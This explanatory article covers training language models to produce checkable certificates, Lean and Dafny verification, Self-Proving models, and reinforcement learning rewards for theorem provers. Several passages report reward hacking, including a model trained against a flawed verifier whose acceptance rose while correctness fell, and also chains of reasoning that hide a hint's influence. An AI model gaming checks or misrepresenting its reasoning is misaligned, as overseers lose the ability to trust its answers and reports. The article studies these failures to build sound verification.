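# Training AI Models to Produce Checkable Proofs of Their Answers: Certificates and Reward Design

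## What is a reasoning certificate, and what can it guarantee?

A reasoning certificate is a derivation or other evidence that comes with an answer and lets a program check the answer without trusting whoever produced it. Computer scientists designed algorithms that produce certificates long before language models existed. Language models write fluent answers that are sometimes wrong, and researchers now try to make them produce certificates too. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, and base the score on the program's check.

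Suppose a model is asked for the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the largest whole number that divides both. It answers 18 and adds two more numbers, 4 and −5. The testing program first checks that 18 divides both 252 and 198 (252 = 14 × 18 and 198 = 11 × 18). Then it computes 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 1008 − 990 = 18. Both tests succeed, so 18 is the right answer.

The divisions show only that 18 is a common divisor of 252 and 198. The equation 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18 rules out a larger one. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 and 5 × 198, so it divides their difference, 18, and cannot be larger than 18.

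A wrong answer cannot pass the check, whatever numbers accompany it. The answer 9 divides both 252 and 198, but it also needs two whole numbers s and t with 252s + 198t = 9, and none exist because every sum of that form is a multiple of 18. The answer 36 can be written as such a sum (8 × 252 − 10 × 198 = 36), but dividing 198 by 36 leaves a remainder of 18.

### Soundness, completeness and cost

A checker is a fixed, hand-written program that accepts or rejects a certificate. Soundness means the checker rejects every wrong answer, whatever certificate accompanies it. Completeness means every correct answer has some certificate that the checker accepts. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines both properties for a more general setting, where the checker may question the model over several rounds and make random choices. In that setting, the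 checker may accept a wrong answer with probability at most s, called the soundness error. This bound must hold against every opponent, including one with unlimited computing power and a copy of the checker's code. For the divisor certificate, s is zero.

Completeness guarantees only that a certificate exists for each correct answer, and the model may not find it. If the model answers 18 and supplies 3 and −4 as the certificate, the sum comes to −36 and the checker rejects, although 18 is right. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) explains that the user can rely on an answer once the checker accepts, while a rejection means that either the answer or the certificate is bad.

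Checking must also take less work than solving. Otherwise the checker could do the whole computation itself and ignore the certificate, as Amit and colleagues note. For the divisor, the check takes two multiplications, one addition and two divisions, however large the numbers. Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the divisor, takes four divisions for 252 and 198 and usually more for larger numbers, so the saving is slight. The saving is larger for harder problems. One algorithm that Alkassar and colleagues studied finds the largest matching in a network, meaning the largest set of links in which no two share an endpoint. Its description and code fill 15 pages in the book on LEDA, the software library it belongs to, while its checker fits on one page.

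A certificate's guarantee depends on a correct checker, and a short checker is easier to get right. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) summarises advice from McConnell and colleagues that a checker should have a simple logical structure or a formal proof of its own correctness, and preferably a running time that grows only in proportion to the size of its input. But even a short checker can be wrong. When Alkassar and colleagues set out to prove LEDA's one-page checker correct, they found that it never tested whether the links in the proposed matching belonged to the network. The mathematics behind the certificate was sound, but it assumed that the program checked this. Alkassar and colleagues therefore proved separately that a valid certificate implies a correct answer and that the program accepts exactly the valid certificates.

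### Explanations, visible reasoning and average accuracy

An explanation gives reasons to believe an answer, and the reader has to judge them. For example, someone could argue that 9 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 because 252 is 28 × 9 and 198 is 22 × 9. The arithmetic is right, but a hurried reader might not notice that 28 and 22 are both even, so 18 also divides both numbers. Researchers use "legibility" to mean how easily a weaker model or a person can check a piece of reasoning. Greater legibility helps, but the reader still has to judge the reasoning, and Amit and colleagues warn that a model may argue persuasively for an incorrect answer.

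Many models also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. That chain can contain mistakes, and it can misrepresent where the answer came from. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) counts a chain as faithful if the prompt influences the answer through the written reasoning. In a typical failure, a misleading hint in the prompt changes the answer but doesn't appear in the reasoning. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Boppana and colleagues, cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), describe "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer.

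A certificate avoids this problem. The numbers 4 and −5 establish the answer 18 just as well if the model guessed it or copied it from a leaked answer sheet. But a certificate gives no information about how the model got there, so it is little help to someone who wants to know why a model did something.

Average accuracy describes a collection of answers, while a certificate concerns a single answer. Amit and colleagues imagine a student who asks a model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The model scores 90% on algebra tests, but the student can't tell from that score whether 42 is right, because this question may be among the 10% the model gets wrong.

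### How Lean checks a proof

Few questions have a certificate as short as two whole numbers. For mathematics in general the certificate is a formal proof, and the checker is part of a proof assistant, software in which people or models write proofs as code and the computer checks every step. Lean is the proof assistant that comes up most in work on language models. A Lean proof starts with a formal specification, a statement in a formal language of exactly what must be proved. Here is a tiny one, with its proof:

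```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hq
  exact hp
```

The top line states that, given a proof hp of proposition p and a proof hq of proposition q, "q and p" is true. The lines below it are tactics, which the Lean tutorial chapter *Tactics* describes as instructions for building a proof. The tactic `apply And.intro` splits the goal into two smaller goals, q and then p. Each `exact` line proves one of these goals using a proof we were given. If the last line were `exact hq`, Lean would report an error there, because hq proves q and the remaining goal is p.

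Lean builds a proof term from the tactics. The term is a complete proof in a small core language, and in this case it is little more than the pair of hq and hp. The kernel, a compact program within Lean, then checks that the term proves the statement. *What is the kernel?*, a page for programmers who want to build their own kernel, explains why it is kept small. The tactics may be complex and full of bugs, but those bugs no longer matter once the kernel accepts the finished term. Nor does it matter if a language model wrote the tactics.

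The approach works even for very large proofs. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker and confirmed the proof the next day, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026). Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

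The kernel establishes only that the statement as written has a valid proof. The Lean reference manual treats what the statement means as a separate question. A formal statement can even exist before any proof does. For example, Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Lean's mathematical library when nobody had a proof. Someone still has to read the statement and decide whether it means what it should.

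### How Dafny checks a program

A program verifier does a similar job for software. It tries to prove that a program meets its formal specification for all inputs, where ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Dafny is a programming language with a verifier built in. This method doubles a number by adding 2 repeatedly:

```dafny
method Double(n: nat) returns (d: nat)
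  ensures d == 2 * n
{
  var i := 0;
  d := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n
    invariant d == 2 * i
  {
    d := d + 2;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification: when the method finishes, d equals 2n. (A `requires` line, which this method does not need, would state what must be true before it starts.) Loops are the hard part, because Dafny cannot know in advance how many times one will run. The programmer therefore supplies loop invariants, conditions that hold when the loop begins and again after every pass. Dafny breaks the whole claim into proof obligations, separate conditions that it must establish before it accepts the program:

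- Both invariants hold at the start, when i and d are 0.
- If they hold before a pass through the loop, they hold after it.
- When the loop stops, they imply d = 2n. At that point i is no longer less than n, and the invariant says i ≤ n, so i = n.
- The loop does stop, since n − i shrinks with each pass and cannot fall below zero.

The University of Scranton's course handout *Proof Obligations in Dafny Programs* gives the rule for turning an assignment into a condition to prove. A condition holds after x takes the value E if the same condition, with E written in place of x, holds beforehand. Applied to the loop body, the rule turns "d = 2i afterwards" into d + 2 = 2(i + 1), which follows from d = 2i. Dafny passes such conditions to Z3, an automatic solver, through an intermediate system called Boogie.

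If we delete the line `invariant i <= n`, the program still doubles every number correctly, but Dafny rejects it. After the loop, Dafny can establish only that i is at least n and that d = 2i, which doesn't rule out that i is greater than n. According to the official Dafny guide, an error can mean either that the code doesn't match its specification or that the prover could not prove the required properties, and it can be difficult to tell which. The invariants serve as the certificate here, as 4 and −5 did for the divisor, so a model that writes correct code without them has given a right answer but no certificate.

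A specification can also be too weak. The guide gives an absolute value method whose specification requires only that the result is not negative, so a method that always returns 0 satisfies it. Dafny also requires more trust than Lean, because no small kernel rechecks the solver's result.

### Turning a verdict into a reward

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, picking each one according to probabilities. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule for choosing outputs. The model makes many attempts, each attempt gets a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. If a checker exists, its verdict can be the reward.

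An outcome reward depends only on the final result, for example 1 if the checker accepts the whole proof and 0 otherwise. A process reward scores individual steps. If the last line of the Lean proof above were wrong, an outcome reward would give the proof 0, the same as nonsense. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) derives a process reward from Lean's error reports, which show where the proof first fails, so the two sound lines can earn more than the faulty one.

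A sparse reward is zero for nearly every attempt, so a model learns little from it. A dense reward also distinguishes between failed attempts. Whether a pass-or-fail reward is sparse depends on the model as well as the checker. The same reward is sparse for a theorem that the model almost never proves, but not for one that it proves half the time. A dense reward need not be a process reward. For example, the share of proof obligations that Dafny can establish is a single score given at the end, but it still distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

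Training favours whatever scores well, including things the designers never intended. Reward hacking means gaining reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure, and it is why soundness against every certificate matters, not just against typical ones. Thousands of scored attempts amount to a search for anything the checker will accept, so a flaw that no honest programmer would ever run into can become the easiest way to get reward.

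Much of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group spread. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model tries one theorem eight times and earns 1 for each proof that the checker accepts. With two successes, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.73.

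| Accepted, out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none rejected |

In the top row, every attempt fails, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A dense reward could still rank those eight failures. The rarer result in a group gets the larger advantage, so, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves produce larger advantages. Standard GRPO also gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, so a good opening line is penalized along with a bad ending.

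The standard deviation in the table uses the group size, 8, as its divisor. Dividing by 7 is also common and would change 1.73 to 1.62. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this choice, and includes a small constant in the formula to prevent division by zero when all the rewards are equal.

Can rewards like these train a model to produce certificates, making it what Amit and colleagues call a Self-Proving model? If so, which rewards work best, a single verdict on the whole proof or finer scores built from the checker's diagnostics? And what can replace the formal checker when there is no formal proof to check? For reasoning in ordinary language, the substitute may be a learned verifier, a trained model that judges whether an answer or derivation is correct and can itself be wrong. An open-ended task, such as writing an essay, has no formal specification or single correct answer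 to check against, so the score may come from a rubric reward, for which a model judges the answer against a list of weighted criteria.

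## Can a model learn to prove its own answers?

A small model can learn to supply certificates for most of its answers, at least in arithmetic. Amit and colleagues set out the theory in 2024 and tested it on the greatest common divisor. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) published the work at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. Their Self-Proving model commits to an answer and then tries to prove to a checker that it is correct. For the greatest common divisor, the proof involves no questions from the checker, so the model writes the divisor, such as 18, followed by the two coefficients that prove it, such as 4 and −5.

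With Self-Proving models, a person proves the checker sound before training starts. Other researchers train the checker along with the model, in setups called prover-verifier games. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) makes the same distinction and groups Self-Proving models with the methods that rely on hand-crafted checkers.

### What verifiability measures

Verifiability is the probability that the checker accepts when a question comes from some fixed distribution and the model produces both the answer and the proof. The distribution, written μ, settles how often each question comes up. In symbols:

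verifiability = Pr[checker accepts], with x from μ, and the answer and proof from the model

Amit and colleagues call a model β-Self-Proving if its verifiability is at least β. The definition doesn't mention the right answer, but if the checker is sound then verifiability implies correctness. Every accepted answer is either right or wrong, so

Pr[accepted] = Pr[accepted and right] + Pr[accepted and wrong]

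Pr[accepted and right] is at most Pr[right]. Pr[accepted and wrong] is at most s, by the definition of the soundness error. Therefore β ≤ Pr[right] + s, and

Pr[right] ≥ β − s

With β = 0.96 and s = 0.01, at least 95% of the model's answers are right. High accuracy doesn't guarantee high verifiability, because a model trained only to give answers can be right 99% of the time and have a verifiability of zero.

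The bound is useful only when s is small. If β is 0.9 and s is 0.4, it guarantees only that at least half the answers are right. s limits the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, so it can be small even when every accepted answer is wrong. If a model gets all of 1,000 questions wrong and s is 0.01, the checker may accept about 10 answers, all of them wrong. This problem doesn't arise for the divisor, where s is zero.

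### Why one guarantee covers every question and the other only the average

Soundness is a property of the checker. A person proves it once, by reasoning about the checker's code, and the proof covers every question and every model, including future ones. Researchers estimate verifiability by testing, and each estimate applies only to one model and one distribution of questions. Amit and colleagues tested on numbers up to 10,000, so their result doesn't show whether the same model would ever produce a valid proof for 100-digit numbers. If it never did, the checker would still reject all its wrong answers, so the user would lose useful answers but wouldn't be misled by bad ones.

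Completeness guarantees that there is an "honest prover", a procedure that always convinces the checker of the right answer, but it guarantees nothing about a procedure that is nearly as good. A trained model will get the multipliers slightly wrong on some inputs, so Amit and colleagues require only a high rate of success, not a proof for every question.

When the checker rejects an answer, Amit and colleagues suggest generating another one or finding a better model.

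### Transcript Learning

Checkers are cheap to run, so a training program can call one as often as it likes. But the checker gives a single verdict at the end, which is a sparse reward for a model that rarely succeeds. Transcript Learning avoids this problem by having the model imitate proofs that are already known to pass:

1. Draw a question from the distribution.
2. Run the honest prover on it. Write down the answer, the checker's questions and the prover's replies as one text, the transcript.
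3. For each token that the prover wrote, compute the probability that the current model gives to that token, and the change in the model's parameters that would raise it.
4. Add up these changes, multiply the sum by the probability that the model gives to the whole transcript, and move the parameters a small step in that direction.
5. Repeat with a new question.

The multiplication in step 4 comes from agreement, the quantity that the method tries to raise. Agreement is Amit and colleagues' term for the probability that the model reproduces the honest transcript exactly. It is never higher than verifiability, because the verifier accepts the honest transcript and may also accept other proofs. For 252 and 198, the numbers −7 and 9 work as well as 4 and −5 (−1764 + 1782 = 18). Raising agreement therefore raises a lower bound on verifiability.

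Amit and colleagues prove that this procedure reaches an expected verifiability of at least 1 − ε if the number of training steps N satisfies

N ≥ 4 × (C × B × L / ε)²

Here C is the largest number of tokens the prover sends in any interaction. The theorem assumes that some setting of the parameters achieves agreement of at least 1 − ε/2, and B bounds the size of the parameters in that setting. L bounds how sharply the model's log-probabilities change with its parameters. Halving the permitted error ε quadruples the number of steps, and so does doubling the length of the proofs.

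The theorem also assumes that agreement is a concave function of the parameters, which roughly means that it has a single hill, so small uphill steps lead to the top. There is no reason to expect this of neural networks. Agreement is also a probability, so it can't fall below zero, and a concave function that never falls below zero over an unlimited space must be flat. For the theorem to make sense, concavity has to be assumed only within a bounded region. The theorem is a reason to think the method trains toward the right goal, but it doesn't predict how a real transformer (the kind of neural network behind language models) will do.

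### Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback

Unlike Transcript Learning, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF) does not need an honest prover that runs in reasonable time. The model answers a question, and the training program runs the same fixed checker (the "verifier" in the name) against the model. The program discards the rejected transcripts and updates the model's parameters to make the accepted ones more likely.

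This amounts to an outcome reward. Rejected attempts contribute nothing, whereas GRPO pushes the model away from them when other attempts in the group succeed. RLVF also rewards any proof the checker accepts, so −7 and 9 get the same reward as 4 and −5. It doesn't need the right answers in advance, because a sound checker rejects the wrong ones.

RLVF cannot improve a model that never produces an accepted proof, because the program discards every transcript and the parameters never change. Random guessing rarely produces an accepted proof. Suppose a model has correctly answered 18 for 252 and 198 and then picks two whole numbers at random between −99 and 99. Only 14 of the 39,601 possible pairs satisfy the equation, about 1 in 2,800. For two numbers near 10,000 with no common factor, the multipliers usually run into the thousands, so random guesses would almost never work. Amit and colleagues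 therefore use Transcript Learning to build a model that succeeds some of the time, and then use RLVF to improve it.

The four researchers prove that the accepted transcripts give, on average, a correct estimate of the direction that raises verifiability, but they don't prove that following that direction leads to a good model. One of them, Paradise, still lists the theory of RLVF as future work in the lecture slides *Self-Proving Models* (2026).

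### The greatest-common-divisor experiment

Amit and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on this problem alone. It had 6.3 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They sampled pairs of numbers up to 10,000 so that numbers between 10 and 100 appeared about as often as those between 1,000 and 10,000. They tested the model on 1,000 pairs it had not seen in training.

They also tried a variant, Annotated Transcript Learning, in which the training text shows how to get to the proof. Euclid's algorithm finds the two multipliers along with the divisor. For 252 and 198 the working goes like this:

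| Division | Remainder in terms of 252 and 198 |
|---|---|
| 252 = 1 × 198 + 54 | 54 = 1 × 252 − 1 × 198 |
| 198 = 3 × 54 + 36 | 36 = −3 × 252 + 4 × 198 |
| 54 = 1 × 36 + 18 | 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 |

The annotated text lists the quotients, the remainders and the multiplier of the first number, up to a fixed number of steps, and ends with the proof. The model learns to write all of this, but the checker receives only the answer and the final two numbers, so checking takes no more work than before.

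In the results below, the last column is calculated from the other two. Since s is zero, every accepted answer is right, so the remaining right answers must be among the rejected ones.

| Training | Correct | Verifiability | Share of rejected answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 97% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% | 95% |
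| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% | 65% |

These figures come from the paper's results table. In the text, the RLVF run instead raises a model's verifiability from 40% to 79.3%. The final values nearly agree, but the gain is 18 percentage points in the table and 39 in the text. Amit and colleagues did only one RLVF run, so it is hard to say how much RLVF typically improves verifiability.

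RLVF needed far more training than Transcript Learning. It took four million iterations, while Transcript Learning took 100,000, with or without annotations. All the experiments used a single graphics processor. The Transcript Learning experiments took about 40 hours altogether, with annotated runs taking about 75 minutes each, while the RLVF run took a month and four days. Despite the shorter training, models that learned from worked solutions did much better than the RLVF model, which had to find its own. I would expect this where worked solutions are readily available, but it doesn't settle much about problems where they aren't.

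In the experiment, longer transcripts with annotations were far easier to learn, presumably because each step in the table above follows from the one before by simple arithmetic, whereas without annotations the model has to jump straight to 4 and −5. This doesn't fit neatly with the theorem, whose bound on training steps grows with the square of the length of the text, so that longer transcripts should be harder to learn if nothing else changed.

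The annotated models did more than copy out the steps of Euclid's algorithm they had seen. A model that only copied those steps could prove only the answers that need no more steps than its annotations showed. Amit and colleagues estimated the share of answers such a model could prove, using 100,000 random pairs for each number of annotated steps, and every annotated model proved a larger share. The experiment doesn't identify what else the models were doing.

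### Right almost always, and unable to prove it

After plain Transcript Learning, the model gave the right divisor 988 times in 1,000 but proved it only 603 times. Of the 397 answers the checker rejected, 385 were right.

Finding the greatest common divisor and proving it are different tasks, even though one algorithm does both. The pairs 252 and 199, and 252 and 197, both have a greatest common divisor of 1, so a model that is good at guessing when the answer is 1 will get both right. But the proofs use different coefficients, −15 and 19 for the first pair and 43 and −55 for the second. Each proof depends on the exact numbers in the pair, and one that is slightly off gets no reward.

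The way the numbers were written probably made the answers easier still. Amit and colleagues wrote them in base 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, following François Charton's finding that transformers learn divisors more easily in bases with many prime factors. In base 210 the last digit shows whether 2, 3, 5 or 7 divides a number, just as the last digit in base 10 shows whether 2 or 5 does. When Amit and colleagues trained models on 68 bases, verifiability also rose with the number of prime factors in the base, but only by a few percentage points.

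Learning to prove answers made the models slightly less accurate. The model that gave only answers was wrong about 2 times in 1,000, while the models that also gave proofs were wrong 11 to 14 times. But users can't tell which of the answer-only model's answers are wrong. The annotated model gives them 960 answers that are certainly right and 40 to recheck, which is more useful when a single undetected error would do serious harm.

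### Checking the final answer and checking the proof

RLVF closely resembles reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a method that has since become standard. In RLVR, a program checks each attempt and returns the reward. Lambert and colleagues used it in November 2024 to train Tülu 3, a family of open language models, and Paradise's lecture describes this as an implementation of RLVF with practical additions. According to the lecture, an eight-billion-parameter model trained this way scored higher on two mathematics tests and one instruction-following test than a model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Researchers later applied RLVR to medicine, robotics and other fields.

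The training loop is the same, but the program checks something different. In most RLVR, it checks only the final result, for example by comparing the model's answer with a stored one. Such a program would reward 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 whatever the model wrote to justify it. It also needs someone to have solved the problem already, so it can't help a user with a new question. RLVR of this kind raises average accuracy but leaves the user in the same position as the algebra student with the answer 42. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that with a Self-Proving model, the fixed checker examines each answer when the model is in use.

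Rewarding only the answer can also stop the model from learning to justify it. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of access policies. Each policy is a program that allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can work out exactly which features force each decision and score an explanation by how well it cites them. Before training, the model scored 0.731 on policies kept out of training.

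When the reward depended only on the decision, nearly every attempt received the full reward from the start. This made all the advantages in a group zero, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. The score ended at 0.714, about where it began. When the reward depended on the cited features, the score rose to 0.871, averaged over two runs. The experiment covered only one kind of task and used a small model, but the divisor task shows the same pattern. A transformer that is right 99.8% of the time would receive almost the whole answer reward without being able to prove anything.

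RLVR in practice also differs from RLVF, as Amit and colleagues defined it, in soundness. Paradise writes that so far the checkers in RLVR "have rarely been provably sound". The bound β − s requires an s that holds against every possible model, so training can't push the acceptance of wrong answers above it. An error rate measured on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee this, because training changes the answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was trained against a flawed verifier, and eventually acceptance kept rising while correctness fell.

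### Beyond one arithmetic task

Shamir's theorem gives an interactive proof for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it takes an extremely long time. But the theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, while a trained model has to find proofs with limited computing power. Amit and colleagues tested only one problem, and they expect harder problems to be harder to learn.

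The greatest common divisor is also unusually well suited to Transcript Learning, because Euclid's algorithm produces as many correct proofs as needed. For problems with no fast way to find proofs, one can start from a proof and build the question from it. For example, multiplying 4 × 14 − 5 × 11 = 1 by 18 gives the pair 252 and 198, along with a proof that their greatest common divisor is 18. But questions built this way reflect whichever proofs were convenient to start from, here ones with small multipliers. Because verifiability is an average over a particular distribution of questions, a model can score high on these questions and much lower on the ones people actually ask.

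Another limitation is that each task needs its own checker and its own trained model. Paradise asks, as an open problem, whether one model could be given the code of any checker from some broad class and learn to satisfy it. A proof assistant offers a partial way around this limitation. Lean's kernel is a single checker that can check proofs across most of mathematics, and Amit and colleagues already count models that write Lean proofs as Self-Proving models for one proof system. But Lean has no equivalent of Euclid's algorithm, because no general procedure proves every theorem in reasonable time. A model can therefore imitate only the proofs that people or models have already found, and has to discover the rest from the checker's verdicts.

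## Can a pass-or-fail reward from a proof checker teach a model to prove theorems?

It can, if the model already proves some theorems before training. A pass-or-fail reward makes a model better at theorems it sometimes proves, but gives it nothing to learn from on theorems it never proves. Researchers who train provers therefore put much of their effort into finding problems the model can sometimes solve.

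### How often a group of attempts gives a signal

With GRPO, a group of attempts changes the model only if some of them succeed and some fail. Suppose each attempt at a theorem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All G attempts in a group succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The share of groups with both outcomes is what remains:

share = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

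| Success probability p | Groups of 8 | Groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 96.6% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 3.2% |

The formula is symmetric, so a theorem the model proves 99% of the time gives a signal as rarely as one it proves 1% of the time.

Larger groups contain a success more often, but they take more compute. At p = 0.001 the model needs about 1,000 attempts per success, whatever the group size. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) needed about 120 seconds to generate and check 32 attempts at each of 16 theorems. At that speed, theorems with p = 0.001 would yield about one useful group every four minutes, and theorems with p = 0.5 would yield 32. He and colleagues update the model only when they have saved up enough useful groups. This avoids wasted updates, but the attempts in the other groups are still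 wasted.

Some training methods use a second network to predict the reward, and compare each attempt with that prediction instead of with the group. When every attempt at a theorem fails, these methods can still push the model away from a failed attempt, but they can't point it toward a working proof because no attempt has found one.

### Starting from imitation

Imitating existing proofs raises p above zero, as Transcript Learning did for the divisor task. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this for its prover AlphaProof. Google DeepMind first trained a network with three billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, Lean's library of formalized mathematics. Each example pairs the state of an unfinished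 proof with the tactic that the human author used next. Training on these examples took about 10 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), while the reinforcement learning that followed took about 80,000.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, started from two seven-billion-parameter provers trained by other groups. They wanted to teach the models to read Lean's error messages and repair a proof within a single attempt. They collected failed proofs, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite them using the errors, and kept the rewrites that Lean accepted. They trained each prover on a few thousand of these repairs and correct proofs, then switched to reinforcement learning. The reward stayed essentially pass-or-fail, with a small extra reward for the right output format. Repairs raise p because the model can fix a mistake before the attempt ends.

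They tested the models on miniF2F, a collection of formal statements of school competition problems. The scores below use pass@32, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 32 attempts succeeds.

| Starting model | Before | After plain reinforcement learning | After training with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B | 63.1% | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.6% | 75.6% | 76.6% |

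Most of the gain in the last column comes from the second chance. When Ji and colleagues counted only the first proof in each attempt, the two models scored 64.7% and 75.4%, so the stronger model's first proofs did not improve.

### Choosing theorems of middling difficulty

Ji and colleagues also filtered the training problems. They had the model attempt each formal statement eight times and kept the statements it proved between one and four times. Training used groups of 24 attempts per statement, and at a success rate of 1/8, about 96% of such groups contain both successes and failures. Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, however. A statement with a success rate of 1% has a 7.7% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, so some very hard statements pass the filter.

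The filter left 3,800 statements for the weaker model and 1,700 for the stronger one. Ji and colleagues think this shortage explains why the stronger model gained so little. A strong model solves the easy problems every time, and there are far fewer harder problems to replace them. The stronger model had also already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so it may have made the easier gains before this training began.

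In *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), Jiangjie Chen, Wenxiang Chen and colleagues at ByteDance filtered their problems in a similar way. They removed statements that their starting model proved more than three times in a trial run or never proved. But they kept statements that the model could prove only with a summary of its earlier failures in the prompt, and trained on them without the summary. The reward was 1 for a complete proof that Lean accepted and −1 for anything else. Over more than 1,000 training steps, the share of successful attempts rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, and the average number of tool calls per attempt fell from about 15 to 10.

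AlphaProof continuously chooses which problems to attempt, using a program called the matchmaker that records recent attempts at each statement. The matchmaker gives priority to statements that are new or that the prover solves only some of the time. It lowers the priority of statements that the prover has solved many times in a row or has failed on repeatedly. After each failure it allows a longer search on the next try, up to a limit, so a statement that looks hopeless gets several attempts before the matchmaker mostly sets it aside.

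### Finding more theorems to learn from

Filtering works only if there are enough theorems to filter, and people have formalized far fewer problems than they have written in ordinary language. Early work made the most of small collections through expert iteration, which Polu and colleagues first applied to theorem proving in 2022. The program searches for proofs, trains the model on those it finds, and searches again with the improved model. A collection that ranges from easy to hard works as a curriculum, because learning from the easy proofs prepares the model for the harder ones. OpenAI's prover from that line of work solved 36.6% of the miniF2F test problems.

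Another early remedy, hindsight relabelling, makes use of failed attempts. If an attempt fails at its goal but establishes something else, the training program records it as a success at that other goal. For example, the numbers 3 and −4 don't prove that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, but they do solve the equation 252s + 198t = −36, so the model can learn from them as a correct solution to that equation.

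Goedel-Prover-V2, an open prover from 2025, was trained on synthetic examples of increasing difficulty. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), which describes a system built on this prover, reports that the eight-billion-parameter version solved 84.6% of miniF2F at pass@32 and outperformed a DeepSeek prover about 80 times its size. Goedel-Prover-V2 also learned to correct its own proofs from compiler errors, so training on increasingly difficult examples may account for only part of the result.

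Self-play goes further and has a model invent the theorems. In the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), which Dong and Ma introduced in 2025, one language model acts as both a conjecturer, which proposes new statements, and a prover, which tries to prove those statements and the original training theorems. *Bourbaki* (2025) describes the conjectures as just beyond the prover's current ability, while *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) calls them "barely provable by the current prover". The second description fits the training method better, since a conjecture that the prover never proves adds no proofs to the training data. The target difficulty rises as the prover improves, so the supply of useful theorems need not run out.

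With 128 attempts per problem, STP solved 57.7% of miniF2F, while DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO, solved 51.6%. The two systems differ in more than self-play, so the comparison is at most weak evidence that self-play helps. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), STP's conjectures tend to collapse onto a few topics even when the starting statements are varied, and its training can be unstable because the data keep changing. Training on conjectures of the right difficulty can also fail to help the prover with the theorems that people want proved.

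### AlphaProof's 80 million statements

Hubert and colleagues had a language model translate about one million problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model produced many translations of each problem, for a total of about 80 million formal statements. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the reinforcement learning.

The translation system was right 60% of the time on 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for high-school students. But a wrong translation is still a precise statement, so the prover can work on it. AlphaProof's matchmaker randomly assigns the prover either to prove or to disprove a statement, and a disproof of a false statement is as good a training example as a proof of a true one. An imperfect translator is therefore good enough for training, though not for telling a user that the original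 problem has been solved.

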